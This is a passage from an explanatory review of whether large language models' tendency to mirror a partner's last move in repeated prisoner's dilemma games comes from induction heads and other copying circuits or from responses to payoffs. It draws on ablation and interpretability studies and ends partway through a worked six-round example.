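# Induction heads and other copying mechanisms as an explanation of mirroring in repeated games

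## Mirroring in repeated games and the copying hypothesis

In a repeated game, the same two players face the same choice in every round, and each then learns what the other did. Economists and biologists use such games to study how cooperation begins and breaks down. Researchers now also have large language models play them against other models, people and simple programs. The models often make the move that their partner made in the previous round. Mirroring means this behaviour, whatever its cause.

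Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) reported a clear case of mirroring in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They described to five models a game with two options, L and R. L was the cooperative option, though the prompt never used that word. They then told each model that in the previous round it had chosen L and the other agent R, and asked for its next move. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose R, the defecting option, in all 50 trials. Llama 3.3 70B chose R in 37.

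Two explanations could each account for the models choosing R. The first is that they were responding to their partner, which had just taken advantage of them, by protecting themselves or retaliating. The second is that they were continuing a pattern in the prompt. R was the letter next to the partner's name, and a language model's basic skill is continuing text, which often means repeating something already in it.

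### The prisoner's dilemma and its standard strategies

The game in those trials was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* describes these payoffs as the most common in the literature.

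In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, since it earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The payoffs are also set so that two players do better by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other, which would give each of them 5 points over two rounds instead of 6.

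When the game is repeated, defecting can score less than cooperating. Suppose the partner cooperates in the first round and then always copies the player's previous move. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation scores 5 and then 0, while steady cooperation scores 6 over the same two rounds. A player who always defects scores 5, 1, 1 and so on, and the total falls behind that of steady cooperation, which scores 3 each round, in the third round.

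That partner is playing tit-for-tat, the rule that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. Tit-for-tat is a memory-one rule, meaning that each move after the first depends only on the previous round. A round can end in four ways, so an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, fully describe any such rule. In the table below, C stands for cooperate and D for defect. The agent's previous move comes first and the partner's second, so CD means the agent cooperated and the partner defected.

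| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Outcomes after which it mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |

The trials described above tested only the CD column, where five of these six rules have a zero, so an agent's defection straight after its partner's is very weak evidence of which rule it follows. Pal and colleagues also asked about the other three outcomes and found that the four models that agreed perfectly after CD followed different rules.

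Mirroring also differs from conditional cooperation, which means cooperating more often after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) measures mirroring directly, with a score named "emulative". The score is the number of rounds in which a player repeats the opponent's last move, divided by one less than the total number of rounds. Two players who cooperate unconditionally both score 1, the maximum, though neither is reacting to the other's moves.

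### How a language model plays

A language model in these experiments gets information about earlier rounds only from the text of its prompt. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues wrote the payoff table as sentences, added a sentence for each past round with both moves and both scores, and ended with a question and the start of an answer, so the model only had to supply the letter of its option. After each round, they added the result and sent the whole text again.

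Studies differ in how much of the game's history they show the model. Pal and colleagues gave one previous round in their main experiment. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used the ten most recent rounds, as Fontana and colleagues had done. Fontana and colleagues chose ten after an odd result with Llama 2, a model from 2023. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 soon settled into defection. When the prompt held the full history, it drifted back towards cooperation, and after about the fiftieth round it was cooperating fully. With a ten-round window it kept defecting, so the length of the text alone had changed how it played. If anything, this is evidence against simple copying, since the longer record held more defections to copy.

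The window also limits which explanations are possible. A mechanism that looks for earlier rounds resembling the present one cannot have produced the letter R in Pal and colleagues' trials, because the prompt contained a single round and so left nothing to search.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream at each token's position. Each of the model's stacked layers reads the residual stream and adds its own output to it. Part of that output comes from feed-forward blocks, which work on each position separately. The rest comes from attention heads, the only components that move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head gives every position up to the current one a weight, with the weights summing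 to 1, and moves a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The weights are computed separately from the information that is moved, so a head can give a high weight to the partner's last move without copying the word itself.

The model in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* is medium-sized, with 48 layers of 40 attention heads each (1,920 in total) and a vector of 5,120 numbers at each position.

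At the last position the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. For a game with two moves only two of these scores matter. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, read the probabilities of the two action words at the point where the move is due and rescale them to sum to 1. This is the same as looking at the logit difference, the score for Cooperate minus the score for Defect. If the difference is Δ, then

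P(Cooperate) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

A logit difference of 0 gives cooperation an even chance, and a difference of 2 makes it about 88 percent likely. Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the logit difference is a sum of contributions, apart from a rescaling at the end. We can therefore ask how much a particular head raised or lowered it.

### What the copying hypothesis claims

The copying hypothesis holds that the partner's last move affects the model's choice through circuits that copy tokens or sequences, rather than through a representation of what the move meant for the payoffs. A circuit is a group of attention heads and other components that together do one identifiable job.

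The simplest version of the copying hypothesis is partner copying, which raises the probability of the action word the partner used last, regardless of its meaning in the game. A less direct version is context-matched copying, which finds earlier rounds that resemble the current one and repeats what the agent did next. Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, are the best-understood components that could do this.

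To respond to its partner's last move, a transformer needs attention heads to carry information about that move from its place in the record to the position where the model answers. We would therefore expect a head that attends strongly to the partner's last move on either account. The accounts differ on what information reaches the answer position and how the model uses it. On the copying account, the word's identity arrives and raises the logit of the same word. On the rival account, the model combines the word with the rules and its own last move into something like "the partner gained 5 and left me with 0", and this shifts the logit difference. This second kind of conditional cooperation is reciprocity, because it depends on how the partner's move affected the payoffs rather than on the word that names the move.

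Stated this way, the hypothesis is falsifiable. The partner effect is the change in the logit difference when only the partner's last move in the prompt is changed. If copying circuits produce this effect, switching them off should remove most of it. If most of the effect remains, the hypothesis is wrong for that model and prompt.

A second test doesn't require looking inside the model. Suppose the rules give the two players opposite labels, so that L means cooperate for the agent and defect for its partner. When the partner chooses L, an agent that copies tends to choose L too, and so cooperates with a defector, while an agent that responds to the payoffs chooses R. Swapping the labels for both players would not distinguish copying from reciprocity, because each label would still mean the same thing for both players, so the two would still lead to the same move.

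The prompts used by Pal and colleagues and by Akata and colleagues both state each player's points right after the two moves. A change in the partner's move therefore changes the printed points too, and a model that seems to be reacting to the letter might be reacting to the points. Experimenters have to vary the two separately to tell which it is. Since the prompts include the payoffs, a lack of payoff information can't explain why a model copies in these games.

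A model may well use both routes, with copying producing, say, a third of the partner effect.

### The rule and the computation behind it

The rule that describes an agent's moves is distinct from the computation that produces them. The two are easy to confuse in tit-for-tat, because the rule is itself an instruction to copy. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) defines it by a single equation, with no payoff term, in which the player's move in each period equals the opponent's move in the period before. The paper classes it as an "unconditional" imitation rule, and *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) also describes it as imitating the opponent's previous action. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) lists "tit-for-tat" and "mirror" as separate programmed opponents, but their definitions differ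 only in that tit-for-tat has a fixed opening move.

A model that only repeats its partner's last move would be hard to exploit. Duersch and colleagues proved that in any symmetric game with two players and two actions, no opponent can ever get further ahead of a tit-for-tat player than the largest payoff gap of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma that gap is 5 points. An opponent gains this lead by defecting while the copier cooperates, and the copier then defects. To get the copier to cooperate again, the opponent must first cooperate while the copier defects, which erases the lead. Being hard to exploit is therefore no evidence that a model has understood the payoffs.

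Quite different computations can also produce the same rule. Duersch and colleagues discuss another kind of imitator, which copies the opponent only if the opponent earned more in the last round and otherwise repeats its own move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent earns more only after CD. The imitator then switches to defection and never switches back, because a defector never earns less than its opponent. Its four probabilities are 1, 0, 0, 0, the same as grim trigger's. With these payoffs, comparing scores every round produces the same record as defecting permanently once the opponent has defected.

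Akata and colleagues found such a record with GPT-4, a model from 2023. They paired it with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated after that first defection, and they called it unforgiving. Partner copying does not fit, since it would have brought GPT-4 back to cooperation once the program started cooperating. Own-move persistence, the repetition of one's own earlier moves, fits very well, because after a few rounds the prompt held a growing run of GPT-4's own defections. But when the experimenters told GPT-4 beforehand how the program would behave, GPT-4 defected in every round, including the first, when there was no run to continue, so something else must have caused at least that first defection.

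Biologists have faced the same difficulty with animals. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) recount how researchers once thought that sticklebacks were playing tit-for-tat when they approached a predator to inspect it. Others disputed this, and it remains unclear whether the fish face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. That doubt doesn't arise with language models, because the experimenter writes the payoffs into the prompt, but it is still unclear whether those payoffs affect the model's choice. Leimar and McNamara argue that biologists should include the mechanisms of behaviour in their game-theoretic models. The case for doing so is at least as strong for language models, because researchers can inspect and alter the mechanisms.

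Even clear evidence of copying inside a model would not show whether its mirroring depends on the payoffs. One model might compute from the payoffs that matching the partner's last move is a good policy, then use copying heads to retrieve that move. Another might copy whatever it reads. Switching off the copying heads would end the mirroring in both. The two models would behave differently only when the payoffs change. If the partner's choice no longer affected the agent's payoff, the first model's policy would no longer favor copying, while the second model would still copy.

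## How language models copy from their context

Either model would need components that copy a word from earlier in the prompt to where the answer goes. Researchers have studied such components closely, mostly on text unrelated to games. An induction head and another attention head form an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences.

### The induction circuit

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the circuit on the string "a b c a b". If the pattern continues, the next letter is "c", and a transformer can predict it in two steps.

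A previous-token head is an attention head in an early layer that attends from each position to the one before it. It writes the identity of that earlier token into the current position's residual stream. In the sequence "b c", the vector at "c" then encodes both the current token, "c", and the previous token, "b".

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | nothing useful |
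| 2 | b | "a came before" |
| 3 | c | "b came before" |
| 4 | a | "c came before" |
| 5 | b | "a came before" |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5 the current token is "b", and the head attends to positions whose vector holds "b came before". Only position 3 matches, so the head copies the token there, "c", to position 5, which raises the logit of "c" as the next token.

Attention heads use separate weights for matching and for copying. For matching, the current position i produces a query vector q, and every position j up to i produces a key vector k. Leaving out a scaling constant, the attention weight from i to j is

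a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m).

In an induction head, the query at the final "b" encodes "b", and the key at position 3 encodes that the previous token was "b". Their dot product is large, so the head gives position 3 most of its attention weight. The token at position 3 does not affect the match.

For copying, each position j also produces a value vector v_j, and the head adds Σ_j a(i, j) W v_j to the residual stream at position i, where W is the head's output matrix. Here only the identity of the token at position 3 matters. An induction head's value and output weights transform the vector for "c" so that it raises the logit of "c", and they do the same for almost any other token.

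The circuit does not depend on what the tokens mean, so in a game record it would treat "Cooperate" and "Defect" just as it treats "b" and "c". It promotes whatever followed the current token earlier in the context, whether or not that was the partner's last move.

### Evidence from training and ablation

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made induction heads widely known. It defines an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. During the second appearance, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass the test by relying on which words usually go together.

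Olsson et al. (2022) investigated how much of in-context learning is due to induction heads. In-context learning here means that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because it has more text to draw on. They measured this as the model's average loss (its prediction error) at the 50th token minus its average loss at the 500th. They applied the measure to 34 transformers at many points in training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

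In-context learning appeared abruptly during training, in what Olsson and colleagues called a phase change. Its measure was below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) before a model had trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5 on average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was big enough to show as a bump in the training curve.

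One-layer models had neither the jump nor induction heads. This would be expected from the circuit, because the match between query and key depends only on the vectors at the two positions. A head can't use what came before a token unless an earlier layer has added that information to the token's vector. The team then changed the architecture so that each position's key could include some of the previous position's key, which gives a single layer the information it needs. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier.

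Later work has studied how the two parts form. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes a small model trained on a synthetic matching task. At step 120, no head did either job. By step 200, the loss had dropped, heads in the first layer had become previous-token heads, and heads in the second had become induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

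Olsson and colleagues also looked at how the phase change affected predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", a sequence that appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". In a game record, the same tendency would raise the predicted probability of the move that had followed the same words before, even if the situation had changed.

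The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablations. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The paper has no ablations for its full-scale models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
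| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The most worrying alternative explanation in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that other heads, which also combine information across layers, might form at the same time as induction heads. A large model has room for many of these, and together they could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

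Feed-forward blocks also matter, even for plain copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, and switching off the single strongest head impaired copying. In Pythia-70m, one of the smallest, switching off that head lowered the paper's copying score by 1.41, while switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

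Copying can also be spread over many heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in its ordinary models, but only 4 in models with a dedicated copying head added to the architecture. We shouldn't expect one head in an ordinary model to do all the copying in a game.

### Which earlier occurrence the model copies

The literal rule does not determine which token to copy when the current token has occurred many times and been followed by different tokens. This is normal in a game record, where every round repeats the same labels. If the prompt ends with the word "Option" and leaves the model to supply the letter, every earlier "Option" matches, including those in the rules of the game.

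Olsson and colleagues proposed a looser form of induction that could deal with this. The literal circuit completes A B … A with B, while the loose version completes A* B* … A with B, where A* only resembles A, and B* resembles B. They compared it to a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar earlier case and predicts a similar outcome.

The evidence was a few heads in the 13-billion-parameter model, all of which also passed the test on random tokens. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended from a word in one version to the word in another version whose meaning should come next. Another was tested on lines that each contained two words and then a number. The number labelled the line's pattern, such as a month followed by an animal. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern, and largely ignored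 "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different pattern. About 65 percent of its attention went to the right places.

These examples were hand-picked, and Olsson and colleagues treated them only as evidence that the idea is plausible. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Feucht and others in which separate "concept induction" heads mattered more than ordinary induction heads for tasks such as translation. Loose matching does seem to occur, but often in different heads from those that copy literally.

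In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested how models choose between conflicting precedents. They built sequences from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and repeated the chunks in random order. Because "a" follows "c" in the second chunk but "b" follows it in the third, a model has to identify which chunk it is in to predict well.

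Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to do this from the prompt alone. Some of their induction heads were static, spreading attention over all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, regardless of chunk. Others, in later layers, were adaptive and came to attend to the tokens from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on. When Saanum and colleagues switched off all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance performance and the largest nearly failed. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

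The same difference appeared in ordinary sentences. One prompt mentioned the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then described someone who saw the Alamo and realised how much they liked "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended to both about equally.

Adaptive heads depend on earlier heads that gather the preceding context. Saanum and colleagues call these context-matching heads, because their output indicates whether the current chunk is of the same kind as the one before it. One of them attended to the previous token, as a previous-token head does. When the team switched it off in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but almost entirely lost its preference for the right chunk. A chain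 of such heads can pass on information from several tokens back. The team found both kinds of head in four other models, including Llama 3.2 3B.

This is the most important extension of the basic circuit for games. Adaptive and context-matching heads together come close to supplying the mechanism that context-matched copying needs. A model with both could reproduce a conditional strategy from its own past moves without using the payoffs. It is unclear whether these heads work as well when 20 or 30 words of rules, scores and labels separate one move from the next, because the tokens in the test sequences were close together.

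In natural text, which earlier occurrence a model copies from also depends on more than the words just before it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared the occurrences that copying heads attend to in novels with those selected by simple rules, such as taking the occurrence with the longest matching run of preceding tokens. The rules' choices improved prediction only 53 to 60 percent as much as the heads' choices did.

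### How much in-context learning reduces to copying

Copying is nearly enough to explain some behaviour that at first seemed to require more. Park and colleagues arranged 16 words in a four-by-four grid and showed Llama 3.1 8B long random walks between neighbouring words. The model learned to name valid next steps. Its internal vectors for the words also came to form a grid, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had rebuilt the map internally and was using it.

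*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler account. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so any word that followed "apple" before is a valid step from "apple" now. With all heads on, the model put about 90 percent of its probability on valid steps after about a thousand tokens. Switching off the 4 strongest induction heads cut this to about 60 percent, and switching off 32 cut it to about 40 percent. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85 percent.

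The grid can arise as a by-product of previous-token heads, which mix each word's vector with that of a neighbour. Over a long walk, this mixes each word's vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and recovered the grid in one step. Switching off the induction heads left the model's internal grid intact but made its predictions worse, so the grid was evidently not enough to produce good predictions.

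The account leaves some things unexplained. With the 32 strongest induction heads turned off, accuracy still rose as the walk got longer, so other components were learning too. Arditi also notes that the grid appears late in the walk, although previous-token heads are active from the start.

Sahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from a repeated sequence, about 32 percent of the total. Training therefore rewarded copying far less. By the end, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent below that of an otherwise identical model trained normally, and it had not gone through the phase change.

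The model still learned tasks whose answers must come from general knowledge, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples. It did better than its twin on 13 of the 22 tasks where the two differed significantly. When the researchers ensured that no example contained the correct answer, it did better on 26 of 28. They conclude that the sudden jump in the measure Olsson and colleagues used reflects exact copying and indicates little about other in-context learning. This considerably weakens the correlational case for large models.

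Minegishi et al., in *Beyond Induction Heads*, found that a model that had to infer the task from examples went through several phases of training, each with its own circuit. Sahin and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt, who found that ablating ordinary induction heads harmed in-context learning less than ablating "function vector" heads, which signal what task the examples illustrate.

Games with two moves favour copying more than most tasks do. Sahin and colleagues note that when a task has few possible answers, a model can score well by copying labels from the examples. In a two-move game, both action words are always in the prompt, and any legal answer is one of them. So the finding that models can learn without copying doesn't show that they play these games without copying.

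A model can also follow another party without copying any words. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located ten heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that carry someone else's opinion into the model's answer. None of the ten was among the seven heads, out of 1,024 in the model, that met both criteria for an induction head. The ten heads also carried an opinion when the prompt described the favoured answer without using any of its words. If similar heads operate in games, a model might follow its partner's move without copying tokens or responding to payoffs.

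### Heads that suppress copying

Some attention heads suppress copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses one in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word is already in the text. The head responds to that prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

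The head's weights fit this description closely. For 85 percent of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96 percent, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's output.

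How much a model copies depends on the balance between heads that promote repeated tokens and heads that suppress them. Attention patterns alone don't show whether a head promotes or suppresses the token it attends to. Sahin and colleagues examined the ten heads in each model that attended most strongly to the token an induction head should copy. Two of the ten lowered that token's logit in the normally trained model, and six did in the model trained without a copying signal.

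In a two-move game, lowering the logit of one action word makes the other more likely. A suppressing head could therefore hide partner copying or even push the model towards the move its partner did not make. Suppressing heads also complicate ablation, because when researchers switch off a copying head, a suppressing head has less to suppress and the output changes less than expected. McDougall and colleagues measured this in a task where GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name. After they switched off the three main heads that copy the name, later heads made up for part of the loss, and 39 percent of that compensation came from two suppressing heads that now suppressed the name less.

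### Repetition and why it persists

A language model that has repeated itself a few times tends to keep doing it, because each repetition raises the probability of the next. Researchers call this self-reinforcement, and the induction circuit may be one reason for it.

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens of rules, and each round of a game adds one position that matches the current token and 20 that don't. Suppose also that an induction head gives a matching position 20 times the weight of any other. After n rounds, the share of its attention that falls on matching positions is

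20n / (20n + 20n + 200) = n / (2n + 10).

This share of attention is 8 percent after one round, 25 percent after five and 33 percent after ten, and it cannot exceed 50 percent. It all favors the same word if the same move followed the label each time, but its effects partly cancel if the moves varied. Real heads are less regular, but the effect should grow fastest in the early rounds and then level off.

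Repetition also makes the matches with earlier text longer. After one repeat, perhaps only the last token matches, but after several the whole lead-up does, and heads that compare longer stretches of text begin to promote the same continuation. The model's output then becomes part of its input, making further repetition more likely.

Along with attention heads, neurons, the individual units inside feed-forward blocks, help models copy from context. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active once a text starts repeating. These neurons cluster at certain depths, which matched the depths of the induction heads in Gemma-2B but matched them poorly in Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

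Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off repetition neurons and induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B. After seeing ten labelled examples, the model had to classify a new sequence as patterned, like "XHXH", or random, like "ZEWF". They recorded how many patterned sequences it still recognised in five versions of the task.

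| Components switched off | Fall in recognition of patterned sequences |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in middle layers | 2 to 7 points |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers | 38 to 68 points |
| 31 strongest induction heads | 53 to 77 points |
| The late neurons and the induction heads together | over 90 percent in three of the five tasks |

Doan and colleagues infer a cascade in which induction heads detect the repetition and then activate neurons that enforce it, but their results allow other interpretations. In a strict chain, fully disabling the heads would keep the neurons from activating, so removing the neurons as well would make no further difference. Removing both had a larger effect than disabling the heads alone, so either the ablation of the heads was incomplete or some neurons get their information from elsewhere.

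The model also got better at recognising random sequences when the induction heads were turned off, so some of the fall may be due to it answering "random" more often.

Their tests on free text show that the components that keep a model repeating itself are not always the ones it relies on to recognise patterns in its prompt. Switching off the late neurons cut repetitive output by up to 40 percent but made the model much worse at the classification tasks. Switching off the middle-layer neurons also reduced repetition, but barely affected classification.

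Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, reached a similar result with sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many features, few of them active at once. In GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found features in the middle and final layers that increased repetition when amplified and reduced it when deactivated.

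These findings might suggest that the heads and neurons are parts of a single repetition mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether the same repeated text always has the same cause. They used three models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Their main results come from the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

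The researchers gave the model the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue, always taking the most probable token. It fell into a loop in 82 percent of cases. These prompts made up the "natural" condition. For the "prompted" condition, they presented each looping passage twice, with no other text before it. Both prompts led the model to produce the same loop, so any difference inside the model could not come from a difference in output.

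After natural prompts, the model gave the looping tokens high probability from the first cycle. After the passage alone, their probability started low and rose steeply once the passage had appeared twice. In later cycles the two conditions converged. Part of the initial gap follows from the design, because Mahaut and Franzon selected the natural prompts for their tendency to loop but did not require a single copy of the passage to produce a loop.

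They also estimated, for each attention head, how strongly its output favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it. Two heads favoured the loop in both conditions. After natural prompts, these heads became fully active only from the second cycle, when the text contained enough repetition to copy. Another head favoured the loop only after natural prompts and worked against it in the prompted condition, and a fourth was active only in the prompted condition.

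After natural prompts, most of the other heads contributed a little to the loop and none opposed it much. In the prompted condition, most were close to neutral, and a few opposed the loop more strongly as it went on. This opposition resembles copy suppression, though Mahaut and Franzon leave the role of these heads open.

In a final test, the model picked at random among its more probable tokens instead of always taking the top one. Once the text contained several cycles, prompted loops mostly continued word for word. After natural prompts, the model often still repeated itself, but it repeated different text. So the prompted loops depended more on the exact sequence in the context, as expected if copying heads caused them.

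Mahaut and Franzon measured what heads favoured without switching any of them off. This is a significant gap because it leaves only correlational evidence that different heads sustain the same loop. The contrast was also weaker in the smallest model, which relied on the same two heads in both conditions. They treat the head results for the largest model with caution because they ran it at reduced numerical precision.

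A long run of identical moves in a game looks more like the prompted condition, since the repeated words are already in the text each time the model chooses. But the prompt also contains rules and scores, which could give the model other reasons to repeat the move.

Pythia may also be unusually prone to loops. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens, always took the most probable next token given only the last two, and counted how often each model got stuck on one token. The four Pythia models got stuck in 37 to 80 percent of cases. Three GPT-Neo models, trained on the same collection of text, got stuck in at most 5 percent. The context was too short to predict how either family would play a game, but the test shows that models with the same training text can differ greatly in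 how readily they repeat themselves.

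## Working out what each kind of copying predicts

Copying heads match the end of the prompt against earlier text, so their effect in a game depends on how the experimenter wrote down the past rounds and on the words just before the answer. We derived the predictions below ourselves by applying the published behaviour of these heads to the text of a game record.

### What the end of the prompt matches

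Suppose each past round is recorded as a line such as "Round 4: You chose C, Opponent chose D.", and the prompt for round 7 ends with "Round 7: You chose". The next token is then the model's move.

A head that matches only the current token, "chose", has two matches in each earlier round, one before the agent's move and one before the partner's. If it attends equally to all these matches, it promotes whichever move the two players together have made more often.

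A head that matches the two tokens "You chose" finds only the agent's own moves in this record. Plain induction therefore predicts that the agent will repeat its own moves, not that it will mirror its partner's.

There is good evidence that heads favour the longer match. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) examines a transformer trained on strings from artificial languages. Previous-token heads in two successive layers passed on the identity of the two preceding tokens, and a later head attended to tokens that had followed the same pair earlier. When the input ended in "nh", this head attended to every letter that had come after "nh". Its attention did not seem to depend on which hidden state of the generating program had produced the letters. In a game, a head like this would match the wording of a round, whatever situation the players were in.

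*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* measured how much extra attention the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B gave to tokens that followed a match in novels. On average, a token after a one-token match got 1.71 times the attention that heads usually gave to tokens at that distance. The figure was 3.80 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more. In our record, the agent's earlier moves follow a three-token match, because a colon precedes "You" every time, while the partner's follow a one-token match. If the figures for novels carried over, the agent's moves would get 4.6 / (4.6 + 1.71), or 73 percent, of the attention that these heads give to moves. Some heads are much more selective, and the strongest had values of 20.7 after a one-token match and 147 after a match of three or more, which would give the agent's moves 88 percent.

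Plain induction could still produce mirroring if a head matched "chose" alone and used only the most recent match. The last "chose" in the record stands before the partner's latest move, so the head would copy that move, which is partner copying. But the copying heads in Mistral-7B did not consistently favor the most recent match. When they predicted the next token correctly and a longest-match rule did not, they had picked the latest occurrence only 35 to 40 percent of the time.

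### Reaching the partner's last move

Context-matched copying requires a head to match a stretch of text long enough to include the partner's last move. If each word, number, punctuation mark and line break counts as one token, that move is the eighth token from the end, followed by a full stop, a line break, "Round", "7", a colon, "You" and "chose".

The round number, such as "7", is different every time. A head that extends its match backwards one token at a time, and stops at the first mismatch, will stop at that number and never reach the partner's move.

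Heads that tolerate mismatches can get past it. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer induction circuit can compare the last k tokens with every earlier stretch of k tokens and count partial matches too, even when the matching tokens are not next to each other. Leaving out the effect of a start-of-text token, the circuit predicts token m with probability

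P(m) = Σ_s w_s · [x_s = m] / Σ_s w_s,

where x_s is the token at an earlier position s, and the bracket is 1 if that token is m and 0 otherwise. The weight w_s is the exponential of a sum, with one term β_r for each position r at which the two stretches agree. If the β values are very large, only exact matches count. If they are all zero, the circuit averages over everything. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial sequences and found the attention patterns that their construction predicts.

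Of the last eight tokens in our record, only the partner's move matches in some earlier rounds and not in others, so a single number, w, describes how such a head weights the agent's earlier moves. Moves that followed the same partner move as the current one get weight w, and the others get weight 1. At w = 1, the head averages all the agent's earlier moves, which is a form of own-move persistence. As w grows, the head approaches pure context-matched copying. A real model could be anywhere in between.

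The construction needs a separate first-layer head for each token it looks back, so eight here. Large models have enough heads for that. They can also pass information along a chain of heads, as the context-matching heads that Saanum and colleagues found appear to do.

Removing the round numbers would be an easy test for strict matching. The partner's last move would then be the fifth token from the end, and all the tokens after it would match earlier ones. If removing the numbers makes a model's answers depend much more on that move, the model is probably using strict matching, whereas reciprocity predicts no change.

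### A six-round record

Take the following record, with round 7 still to be played.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | D | C | D | D | C |
| Agent | C | C | D | C | D | D |

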